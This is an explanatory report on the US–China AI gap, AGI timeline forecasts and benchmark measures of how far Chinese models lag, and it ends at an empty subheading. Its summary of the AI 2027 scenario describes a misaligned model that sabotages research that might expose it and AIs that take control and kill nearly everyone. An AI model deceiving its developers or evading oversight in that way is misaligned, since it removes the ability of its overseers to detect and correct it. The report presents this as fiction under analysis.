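# The US–China AI gap if AGI arrives in the early 2030s

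## Why the date of AGI matters to the US–China AI gap

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are trying to build it in the United States, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said they want to build it too. American models have generally been more capable so far, and a good deal of American policy toward China is based on the assumption that they will still be ahead when AGI arrives. Whether they will be depends partly on when that happens. In 2025 many strategists expected AGI around 2027, when China would still be short of advanced chips. If it comes in the early 2030s instead, Chinese chipmakers and AI developers will have had several more years to catch up, and both governments will have had more time to respond.

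AI models improve mainly because developers use more computing power, known as compute, and find better methods for using it. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, need the most compute. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 25,000 specialised chips and that experts expect the number could run into the millions by 2030. Methods spread easily because researchers publish papers, change employers and study one another's products. Chips are much harder to get. Almost all of the best ones are made by one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

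In October 2022 the Biden administration used that dependence to impose export controls, which limit the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines for making them. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, worry about AGI was part of the motive, and it grew after the release of ChatGPT a month later. Officials came to think that AGI was close, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whichever country had it first would dominate for good. Export controls mostly delay a large and determined country, since it can eventually learn to make its own chips, but a delay was all Washington needed if AGI was only a few years off.

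The lead is the number of months between one country's best model reaching some level of ability and the other country's best model reaching it. If one phone maker releases a camera that takes sharp pictures by candlelight in January and its rival does so in July, the first has a lead of six months. That lead is a measure of delay, and how much better the leader's current phone is depends on how fast cameras are improving. Buyers will barely notice a six-month lead in a year when cameras hardly improve, but it may decide which phone everyone buys in a year when they improve a great deal. Similarly, a lead in AI would matter a lot if progress speeds up sharply just before AGI.

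### The AI 2027 scenario

The worry about a later AGI date grew out of *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025 that narrates the arrival of superhuman AI almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander made it readable. The team picked 2027 because they thought it was the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later. Many readers missed this distinction, which the team explained in a note in November 2025.

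In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain focuses on AI that is good at AI research. Each model helps build the next one faster, a feedback loop that forecasters call an intelligence explosion. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a model that writes code better than its best engineers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September the successor is better than any human at AI research, and the company makes a year's worth of progress in methods every week. Superintelligence, AI far better than the best human at every cognitive task, follows in December.

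China starts the story well behind. In mid-2026 it has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and its leading company, DeepCent, trails OpenBrain by about six months. The Chinese government then pools the country's researchers and chips, and in February 2027 its spies steal an OpenBrain model's weights (the trained numbers that make up the model). By August DeepCent is two months behind, and its AIs speed up its research about tenfold, compared with about 25-fold at OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's September pace, two months would contain more than eight years of ordinary progress in methods, unless the research hit its limits first, which the team expects would soon happen.

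OpenBrain's safety researchers then find signs that their newest model is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that it is sabotaging research that might expose it. They want to shelve it, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind. In one ending, OpenBrain keeps racing, the AIs gradually take control of everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to slow down. The researchers train a weaker model whose reasoning they can read, and by December OpenBrain's lead has gone. It pulls ahead again only because the President has made the other leading American companies sell it most of their compute, giving it five times as much as China's project has.

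So the happier ending depends on a few months of lead and a large reserve of chips. In an August 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), Lifland said the team had tried for a while to write a good ending that would hold up even if a slowdown of two or three months was too short to make AI safe. They could not find a realistic one because the geopolitical assumptions it needed were too hard to believe.

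A scenario like this is mainly evidence of what its writers find plausible, but it does make predictions that can be checked. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project judged that AI had been advancing at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the speed it had predicted. It thought the six-month Chinese lag was "basically right", but the pooling of Chinese chips and researchers, which it had predicted for mid-2026, had apparently not happened. The team was assessing its own predictions, though the last finding counts against it.

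### What its authors conceded about the 2030s

Many readers thought that the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project replied in 2025 with *Why America Wins*, which keeps China three to six months behind through 2028 because it has less compute. By the team's estimate, the United States had about five times as much. To close that gap, China would have to make its own advanced chips, but its leading manufacturer, SMIC, was far behind TSMC. Catching up would require a kind of lithography machine that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has ever built. The team expected China to succeed eventually, but not in time to matter by 2027.

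The team estimated when this argument would stop holding. If America kept enforcing its export controls poorly, China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s. Strict enforcement, extended to equipment and components, could delay that to the late 2030s. They wrote that if they had overestimated the speed of AI progress and the intelligence explosion did not happen until the 2030s, "we agree China will be in a strong position". They also conceded that China's ability to build power plants faster would become an advantage later, though not in 2027 and 2028, when chips would run short before power did.

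A strong position is not necessarily a lead, and the team puts no number on it. Their range for when China achieves chip independence also covers most of the 2030s. AGI in 2031 after years of strict controls would be quite different from AGI in 2036 after years of lax ones, and the team suggests in the same post that strict enforcement could preserve a strong American lead until 2035 and beyond. But the original argument that America stays ahead in 2027 despite enforcing its own rules badly does not hold if AGI arrives later.

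Another part of the argument weakens with time, although the team did not say so. Critics had pointed to China's larger supply of scientists, and the team replied that people cannot make up for missing chips, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the team's model of an intelligence explosion, a thousandfold increase in research labour, all of it as good as the best human researchers, speeds up progress only twenty-five-fold, so a Chinese advantage of two to four times in talent would matter little. But this reasoning applies to a country that is short of chips. If China had closed the compute gap by the 2030s, its extra scientists would be an advantage, though perhaps a small one if AIs were doing most of the research by then.

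### What a later date would change

A delay helps China catch up, but it also gives both countries more time to learn how to make AI safe and to negotiate. The first effect is more certain. Chinese firms will keep building chip factories regardless, because they have customers waiting and a government that wants them to. Safety research and diplomacy happen only if people choose to pursue them, and years can easily pass without that. The value of early safety research is also uncertain. In *AI 2027*, the researchers make their breakthrough by interrogating a misaligned model they already have. Extra years before such a model exists would not offer the same opportunity, though there would be more trained people and better tools by the time one did.

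The AI Futures Project has since recommended delaying superintelligence deliberately. In its new scenario, *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July 2026, superintelligence would have come in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments together hold it off until 2040. Kokotajlo discussed how the two might reach such an agreement in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) presented later that summer. A decade gained this way differs from a few years' delay caused by difficult research, because under an agreement both sides hold back, whereas during a research slowdown they keep competing while Chinese chips improve.

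It is therefore unclear whether a closer race would be more dangerous. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is reluctant to shelve a model it distrusts because its lead is only two months, and having no lead would probably make it more reluctant. On the other hand, a government that cannot hope to get far ahead has less to gain from cutting corners. The fear of permanent domination by the other side, which drives much of the racing in the story, should also fade if both sides expect to reach AGI within weeks of each other. Which effect is stronger depends on details that we can't work out by intuition.

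The date of AGI also affects whether a lead would still be worth having. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act now against the evasion of export controls and against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It thinks a lead of that size by 2028 would be enormously valuable and would help with engaging Chinese experts on safety. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers and would gain from such measures. Still, a lead of that size would help with safety. OpenBrain's slowdown used up a lead of about two months, and a company with an 18-month lead could have slowed down for that long several times over. But if AGI comes in 2032, the United States would have to hold on to a lead secured in 2028 for another four years before it could use any of it.

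The date of AGI could also affect the chances of a US–China agreement on AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, China is behind in August 2027 and sounds out American diplomats about arms control, but Washington would rather extend its lead. By December of the scenario's slowdown ending, the two sides' models are about equally capable, and diplomats consider a joint pause, a merged research project and an international inspectorate. Engineers on both sides have been working on ways to check compliance, such as hardware that reports what a chip is running. The talks fail because neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither believes the checks would catch cheating. America also still has five times as much compute, and China fears falling behind again permanently. If China were making its own chips in the 2030s, it would negotiate from a different position,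 which the scenario does not explore.

### Is the gap narrowing, and is AGI late?

These questions assume that China is closing the gap and that AGI will come later than strategists expected in 2025. As of December 2026, people dispute both assumptions.

Most of the evidence from the summer and autumn of 2026 suggested that the gap was small. In August, *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rated China's AI models at parity with those of a "G7+" group of advanced economies, with the G7+ dominant in semiconductors and China ahead in energy. In September, *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026) quoted the China scholar Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put the difference in performance at around 3 percent, the smallest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026).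 But in late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models may fall as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Part of the disagreement comes from the units, since a difference of a few percent on a test can correspond to a lag of a few weeks or most of a year.

The outlook for chips is no more settled. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American labs have ten to a hundred times the computing resources of Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (2025) argues that extra time will not let Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, catch up. Washington has also changed its chip export rules twice in a year. It began to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip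 to China case by case in January 2026, as IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) describes, and tightened the controls again in November.

Some observers doubt that China is racing toward AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's main AI plan, does not mention AGI, that the current Five-Year Plan only promises to "explore development paths" toward it, and that the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute. If they are right, China could use extra years before AGI mostly to put AI into factories and offices, and its growing chip supply would do less to close the frontier gap than the chip counts suggest.

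The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts later during 2025 and then earlier again. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for fully automated coding, a milestone on the way to AGI, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the team's August forecasts were slightly earlier still. If AGI follows soon after that milestone, the chips China might be making in the early 2030s will come too late to affect who reaches AGI first.

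## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

An AGI forecast gives a probability for every year, and people usually summarize it by its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AGI will exist. The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first, Automated Coder, is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to write software. The second, AGI, is a higher bar, which the project defines as an AI at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

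### Later in 2025, sooner in 2026

When *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Two versions of their model put a milestone slightly harder than Automated Coder in 2027 and 2028. Lifland suspected that the model was missing things, so he put that milestone in 2030 and AGI a year later. Over the next nine months, Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI to the end of 2030 and Lifland moved his to the start of 2035, after they corrected mistakes in the model and new evidence showed that AI tools were slowing some programmers down. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a rebuilt version released in December, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old model did, largely because the team now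 expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

Several newspapers reported the new forecasts as a retreat from 2027. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* contrasted the new dates, in the early 2030s, with the earlier 2027. The team objected that such reports compared 2027, which had been its most likely year, with new dates based on medians. Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half.

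In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts earlier again. Lifland's median for Automated Coder went from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his and Kokotajlo's medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that measures the time horizons of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes with a given success rate. The team had thought that this horizon doubled every five and a half months. After adding newer models to the data, Kokotajlo estimated four months and Lifland four and a half. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

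The August 2026 update, still the team's latest in late November, moved its forecasts slightly earlier again. Readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's post quoted Kokotajlo's new AGI median as November 2028, within months of his median when *AI 2027* came out. Lifland's median had also moved later in 2025, and the update probably reversed only about half of that shift. Although Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, his probability of AGI by the end of 2027 fell from 25 to 23 percent, and his most likely year moved from 2027 to 2028.

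Other forecasters went back and forth in much the same way. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that tracks these revisions, found that only one of the people it followed moved their forecast earlier during 2025, but that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 did so. The revisions of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, are the easiest to compare because he kept to one milestone and one date. At the start of 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance that AI would be able to do all of AI research and development (R&D) by the start of 2029. He cut that to about 15 percent in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). By the spring of 2026 he had raised it to just under 30 percent, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), after seeing AI agents complete programming projects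 that would take a person months or years, provided that a computer could easily check the result.

Some forecasters also misjudged the near future. Ajeya Cotra, another well-known forecaster, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January, and by early March her figure for the time horizon already looked too low, as she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). This is a reason to take the recent shortening of timelines seriously, but also to avoid relying heavily on anyone's median, since a forecaster who moves an estimate two years later and then two years sooner within 18 months could easily change it again.

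### What a trend model can show

The August update derives the date of Automated Coder in three ways: from time horizons, from the revenue of the leading AI company, and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, and its simplest version needs only three numbers. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, so the gain over unaided work is 1. He thinks that gain doubles every five months, and that Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of about 20, a gain of 19. The wait is then

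months = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21,

which, counted from August 2026, gives May 2028.

The result depends on the accuracy of the three numbers, and even the present uplift is disputed. METR measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, which is probably an underestimate because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Anthropic's staff gave an average estimate of 4 in an internal survey in April 2026. The formula gives the autumn of 2027 if today's uplift is 4, the spring of 2029 if it is 1.2, and the spring of 2030 if it is 1.04. Forecasts based on time horizons depend even more on judgement. Kokotajlo thinks an AI that reliably finishes one-year tasks would be enough for Automated Coder, while Lifland's median requirement is 125 years. Lifland calculated in a reply to a reader of the AI Futures Project's April update that this difference alone moves the date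 by 14 months.

The team found it encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same three people chose the inputs to all three methods. They admit that they may have unconsciously favored their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he settled on his own figures.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI does a growing share of the work of building its successors, makes it harder to forecast AGI by extending current trends. A forecast that ignores it will give too late a date, because progress will speed up as AI takes over more of the research. But current trends already include some help from AI, so a modeller who attributes them to human work alone and then adds the AI speedup counts part of that speedup twice. The AI Futures Project found a version of this mistake in its own code, which had made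 its predicted dates too early, and corrected it in August.

Even a perfect extrapolation predicts only when a measured quantity will reach a given level. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* points out that two people who expect the same test scores can still disagree by many years about when AGI will arrive, because one of them thinks the tests are a poor measure of progress toward it.

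### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Much of the case for early dates depends on this question. Anthropic has published the most evidence, which Rob Wiblin reviewed for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (July 2026). By then Claude was writing 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, and each employee was shipping eight times as much code as 18 months earlier. Claude's success rate on the harder, open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10 to about 75 percent in nine months.

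But code is only part of the research, and as AI writes more of it, researchers spend their time on other things. Choosing what to try is harder to automate. In cases where Anthropic's researchers later thought they had gone in the wrong direction, the company found that its Mythos model would have proposed a better one 64 percent of the time. Where the researchers thought they had chosen well, the figure was 20 percent. AIs did the judging in both cases. Greenblatt also found that AIs have poor research taste and judgement, and that these improve more slowly than their other skills. However, Brendan Halstead, the third author of the August update, cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers.

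In early July, Wiblin also looked for the speedup in the models' test scores. Mythos brought six months' worth of progress in about three, by Anthropic's index of those scores. Progress returned to its old pace over the next two months, even though staff were now using Mythos for their research. He thought the jump more likely came from training a much bigger model than from AI speeding up research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation. Google DeepMind has not reported a comparable speedup. According to its documentation, Gemini 4 Argon has not reached the company's alert thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research. In October, FutureSearch estimated a roughly 31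 percent chance that the company would report crossing one by the end of 2027.

If AI took over all the research staff's work, a shortage of chips for testing ideas might still prevent explosive progress. Research problems also get harder over time. An AI researcher told Wiblin that some tasks that took him a year as a doctoral student a decade ago would now take an afternoon, and that this enormous gain had only kept progress roughly steady. This is an anecdote about software libraries, and AI that also had better ideas than people might have a different effect. But it explains how informed people can accept all of Anthropic's figures and still expect AGI in the 2030s.

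### Surveys, crowds and definitions

The longest forecasts come from people with less stake in the question. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a survey, run from 20 April to 11 May, of AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of predicting events. The Institute defined AGI as a publicly sold AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such an AI existed. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The experts gave a 25 percent chance of this by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065.

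The forecast is conditional, and multiplying it by the probability of the condition gives roughly a 20 percent chance by 2039 and 40 percent by 2050. The panel's unconditional median is therefore later than the headline year. A question about what a panel will agree on also differs from a question about what will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its earlier report on the same panel, because of an error involving a question of this kind. The blogger titotal has explained the error in full.

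Surveys can also go out of date quickly. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

It is unclear how much of the gap between Kokotajlo's 2028 and the panel's 2050 comes from their different definitions of AGI. Definitions can move a single forecaster's date by years. Greenblatt's median is early 2031 for the point at which AI companies would do better to fire all their human researchers than to go back to the AI of 2020. The median for the same point across the AI supply chain and the means of winning a war, including factories and mines, is late 2034. Either could reasonably be called AGI. The panel's definition is stricter than Kokotajlo's in some ways, since the AI must be on sale, affordable and good at every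 office job. But it only requires the AI to match a 90th-percentile professional, while his requires it to match the very best experts, and that difference should make the panel's date earlier.

The remaining disagreement is probably about messy work. AI does best where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train it on millions of attempts. Wiblin's evidence on messier work was mixed. In a simulated vending-machine business, the best models made about $10,000, while the designers thought a good human player could make over $60,000. An AI that manages a café in Stockholm opened it, hired two baristas and sold coffee, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The AI also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that could not cook them. Someone who expects such failures to disappear as quickly as coding errors did will forecast AGI around 2028, while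 someone who thinks they need a different kind of training could reasonably forecast it decades later. Nobody has a good measure of whether AI is closing the gap on messy work.

Prediction platforms fall in between. On 4 September, a reader of the August update reported that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was February 2033. Users can update their forecasts the day news breaks, and the platform scores their accuracy. But it can't score their AGI forecasts until AGI arrives, so their track records come from other, mostly nearer-term questions.

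### What insiders expect

People inside the companies see models months before anyone else, and they give the earliest dates. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if the scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, hold for another year or two, the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". That would put its arrival in 2027 or 2028. His co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of fully automated AI R&D by the end of 2028 at over 60 percent, according to X-Risk Daily's *Anthropic co-founder predicts 60%+ chance of fully automated AI R&D* (2026). Greenblatt's figure for nearly the same event was less than half that, so little of the difference comes from definitions.

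Anthropic said it expected extremely capable AI by early 2027. Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, expects this prediction to be clearly proven wrong by mid-2027.

Some people outside Anthropic's leadership also forecast early dates. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects were still predicting automated AI R&D sooner than the team did, in public and in private.

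These people have reasons other than the evidence to believe in early dates. Their companies raise money on the promise of AGI, and people who doubt it are less likely to apply for jobs there. Lifland used to discount short timelines in AI and AI safety circles for this reason, and his own project arguably deserves the same discount. In his September essay, Amodei asks the industry to slow down, which fits a sales motive somewhat less well, though warning that a product is dangerously powerful can also advertise it. The AI Futures Project gives insiders' predictions a little weight, reasoning that if nobody at the companies expected automated coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it.

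### One forecast, three periods

It helps governments to turn a forecast into the chances of AGI arriving by the end of 2028, between 2029 and 2034, or later. Halstead's August forecast is convenient for this because he published probabilities for two dates. The team's model gave about a 70 percent chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60 and 80 percent.

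If the 60 percent is spread evenly over the roughly 40 months between his forecast and January 2030, and the next 20 percent evenly over the five years after that, Automated Coder has a 42 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2028, 38 percent in 2029–2034 and 20 percent later. AGI should take longer. Lifland once allowed a year between the two milestones, and Greenblatt's median for a similar gap is about a year and three-quarters, so the table shows the whole forecast moved one year later and two years later.

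| Time from Automated Coder to AGI | AGI by end of 2028 | AGI in 2029–2034 | AGI in 2035 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 38% | 20% |
| One year | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| Two years | 7% | 65% | 28% |

The even spread is crude, and the gap between the milestones would not be a fixed number of years. Halstead's figures also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would shift some of the probability to later columns. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel would put at least 80 percent in the last column. Weighting Halstead's one-year row and the panel equally would therefore put at least half there.

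With a one-year gap between the US and China, a plan for AGI by 2028 has about a three in four chance of being wrong. It assumes that China will still be short of chips, which is reasonable for 2028 but much less so for 2034. A government that planned only for the early 2030s would ignore a roughly one in four chance that AGI arrives sooner. For 2035 or later, it would need a plan that works even if China makes all its own chips. It also can't wait to see which date is right. If inspectors need five years to develop a way to check what a data centre is running, they will be too late for AGI in 2028 and will be ready for AGI in 2032 only if they start now.

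## Tests of how far Chinese models lag

Estimates made in 2026 of the American lead over Chinese models range from a little over one month to ten months. Nearly all of them use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that testers can give to any model. Researchers mostly agree about the scores but disagree about which tasks and models to compare.

### Counting the months

To measure a lag, a researcher takes the score of the best Chinese model, finds the date on which an American model first scored at least as high, and subtracts one release date from the other. The research group Epoch AI publishes scores that make this easy. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one number using item response theory, a method from educational testing that treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. In the simplest version, the chance that a model solves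 a task depends only on the gap between the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

P(solves the task) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

A model whose ability equals a test's difficulty succeeds half the time. The method estimates all the abilities and difficulties together, so a good score on a hard test raises a model's rating more than the same score on an easy one, and it can rate a model that hasn't taken every test.

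On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the ECI. In Epoch AI's table, the first American model to score that high was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025. The lag is therefore

20 April 2026 − 18 November 2025 = 153 days, or about five months.

Five months is a low estimate, because Gemini 3 Pro is a better model than K2.6. The last American record that K2.6 had beaten was GPT-5's 150.0, set on 7 August 2025, more than eight months earlier. If the top American score rose steadily between GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, it passed K2.6's 151.6 in late September, and the lag was nearly seven months. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 runs from 148.4, which is below GPT-5's score, to 159.3, which would have put it ahead of every American model then in the table. The uncertainty about the lag is probably smaller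 than that range suggests, because some of the error affects all models alike, but a lag calculated from one model can easily be off by two or three months.

Because models are released at irregular intervals, one way to measure the lag is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) used this method in July for Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. Comparing it with the nearest American models gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months on the ECI, and the trend lines gave 6.1 months.

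All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as capable as Chinese models are now. A government that hopes to use a lead wants to know how long China will take to match today's best American model, which nobody can measure until it happens. By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. That is about twice the lag measured by looking back, but it assumes China's trend continues.

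### The same models, measured differently

Epoch AI, which has the longest record, found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, never by less than four or more than 14, and that every model at the frontier in that time was American. That record runs to at least December 2025. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers. In October 2025 it found that open models were three months behind on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) updated the figure in May and found an average lag of four months since January.

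Epoch also gave the gap in points, seven in October and eight in May, but these figures don't establish a trend because it revised the index in between. In October, it described the gap as similar to the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. On the revised index in May, those two models were less than three points apart.

The US government has measured a longer lag. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on nine benchmarks in five subjects. Two of the benchmarks were not public, and CAISI chose all nine before it saw the results. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about as good as GPT-5 and so about eight months behind. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag was about two months. Using a simpler form of Epoch's statistical method, CAISI put V4 Pro 460 points below GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same week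 as V4 Pro. On CAISI's scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times V4 Pro's.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compared the June model from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) with GPT-5.2 from the previous December, a lag of six months. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were only weeks or months old.

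Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, another average of benchmark scores, gives the shortest lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to measure how far behind each record-setting open model was. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind and DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months, the smallest gap in the series. A month later, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the index, just below Anthropic's Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59, and scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had also beaten both of those models in a test of front-end coding, while American officials and company leaders were taking comfort in estimated lags of six to 12 months.

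The table compares these results. The middle column uses CAISI's estimates for the first two models and scaling01's ECI estimate for Kimi K3. The last column comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model and release date | Lag on the Artificial Analysis index | Lag on a broader set of tests | Lag in cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 2.2 months | about 8 months | 5 to more than 7 months |
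| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 3.4 months | about 6 months | 4 to 7 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2–1.6 months | 4.4–5.3 months | no estimate in months |

For each model, the broader tests give a lag at least two and a half months longer than the Artificial Analysis index does. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), which has the most recent figure based on that index, puts the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models on sale. If the broader tests still differ from the index as they did in the summer, they would put it five or six months behind, but that is an extrapolation.

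### Why the answers differ

Much of the difference probably comes from developers preparing for the tests. A company that knows which benchmarks people will quote can train its model on similar tasks, or leave the test questions in its training data. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's maths contests, which are public. But on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which the model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent to Opus 4.6's 60. GLM-5.2, which is two months newer, scored 42 percent on PortBench, about the same as V4 Pro given the margin of error.

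A comparison of open and closed models on 17 benchmarks, made in the first half of 2026, found the same pattern on a larger scale. It measured the time between a closed model passing a threshold on a benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and an open model passing the same one. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The private figure may be somewhat too high. Several of the private benchmarks were only partly private, and where American developers had seen some of the material, their scores would have been inflated. Testers also often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores. Hosting faults can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it controlled and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores as a check.

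Epoch AI has a test that developers are less likely to have prepared for, in which models look at photographs of half-built IKEA furniture and answer questions about the assembly. Epoch's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, reports that open models were about seven months behind on this test in September 2026.

The choice of subjects has a similar effect. Tests of agents and short coding tasks make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, according to scaling01, and Chinese companies are strongest at coding. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026), who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, gives a reason to expect this: public code is plentiful, and coding is one of the subjects where a computer can check the answers. When Moonshot released Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks, of which 24 tested vision or agents and none tested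 advanced mathematics. Epoch's early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, placed Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

Some tests have become too easy to separate the models. On a set of Stanford maths contest problems for high-school students, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8 percent and Mythos Preview 95.0. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 and Mythos Preview 57. An average that includes many nearly perfect scores will show a difference of a few percent, like the 3 percent China Daily reported in October, even if the models are far apart on harder tasks.

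#### Models that nobody outside can test

Benchmark comparisons date a model from its release, but a lead in building AI begins when a company's own staff can use the model. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, according to scaling01. Anthropic launched it to a limited group on 7 April and released a comparable model, Fable 5, to the public in June. A lag counted from the public release would be about three and a half months shorter than one counted from February. Chinese companies also keep models back. Abdullahi reported in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work. American companies probably hold theirs longer because they do more safety testing, and scaling01 thinks this adds perhaps a month to the true lag. The difference could be larger when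 American companies have a model they consider too dangerous to sell.

#### "Open-weight" as a stand-in for "Chinese"

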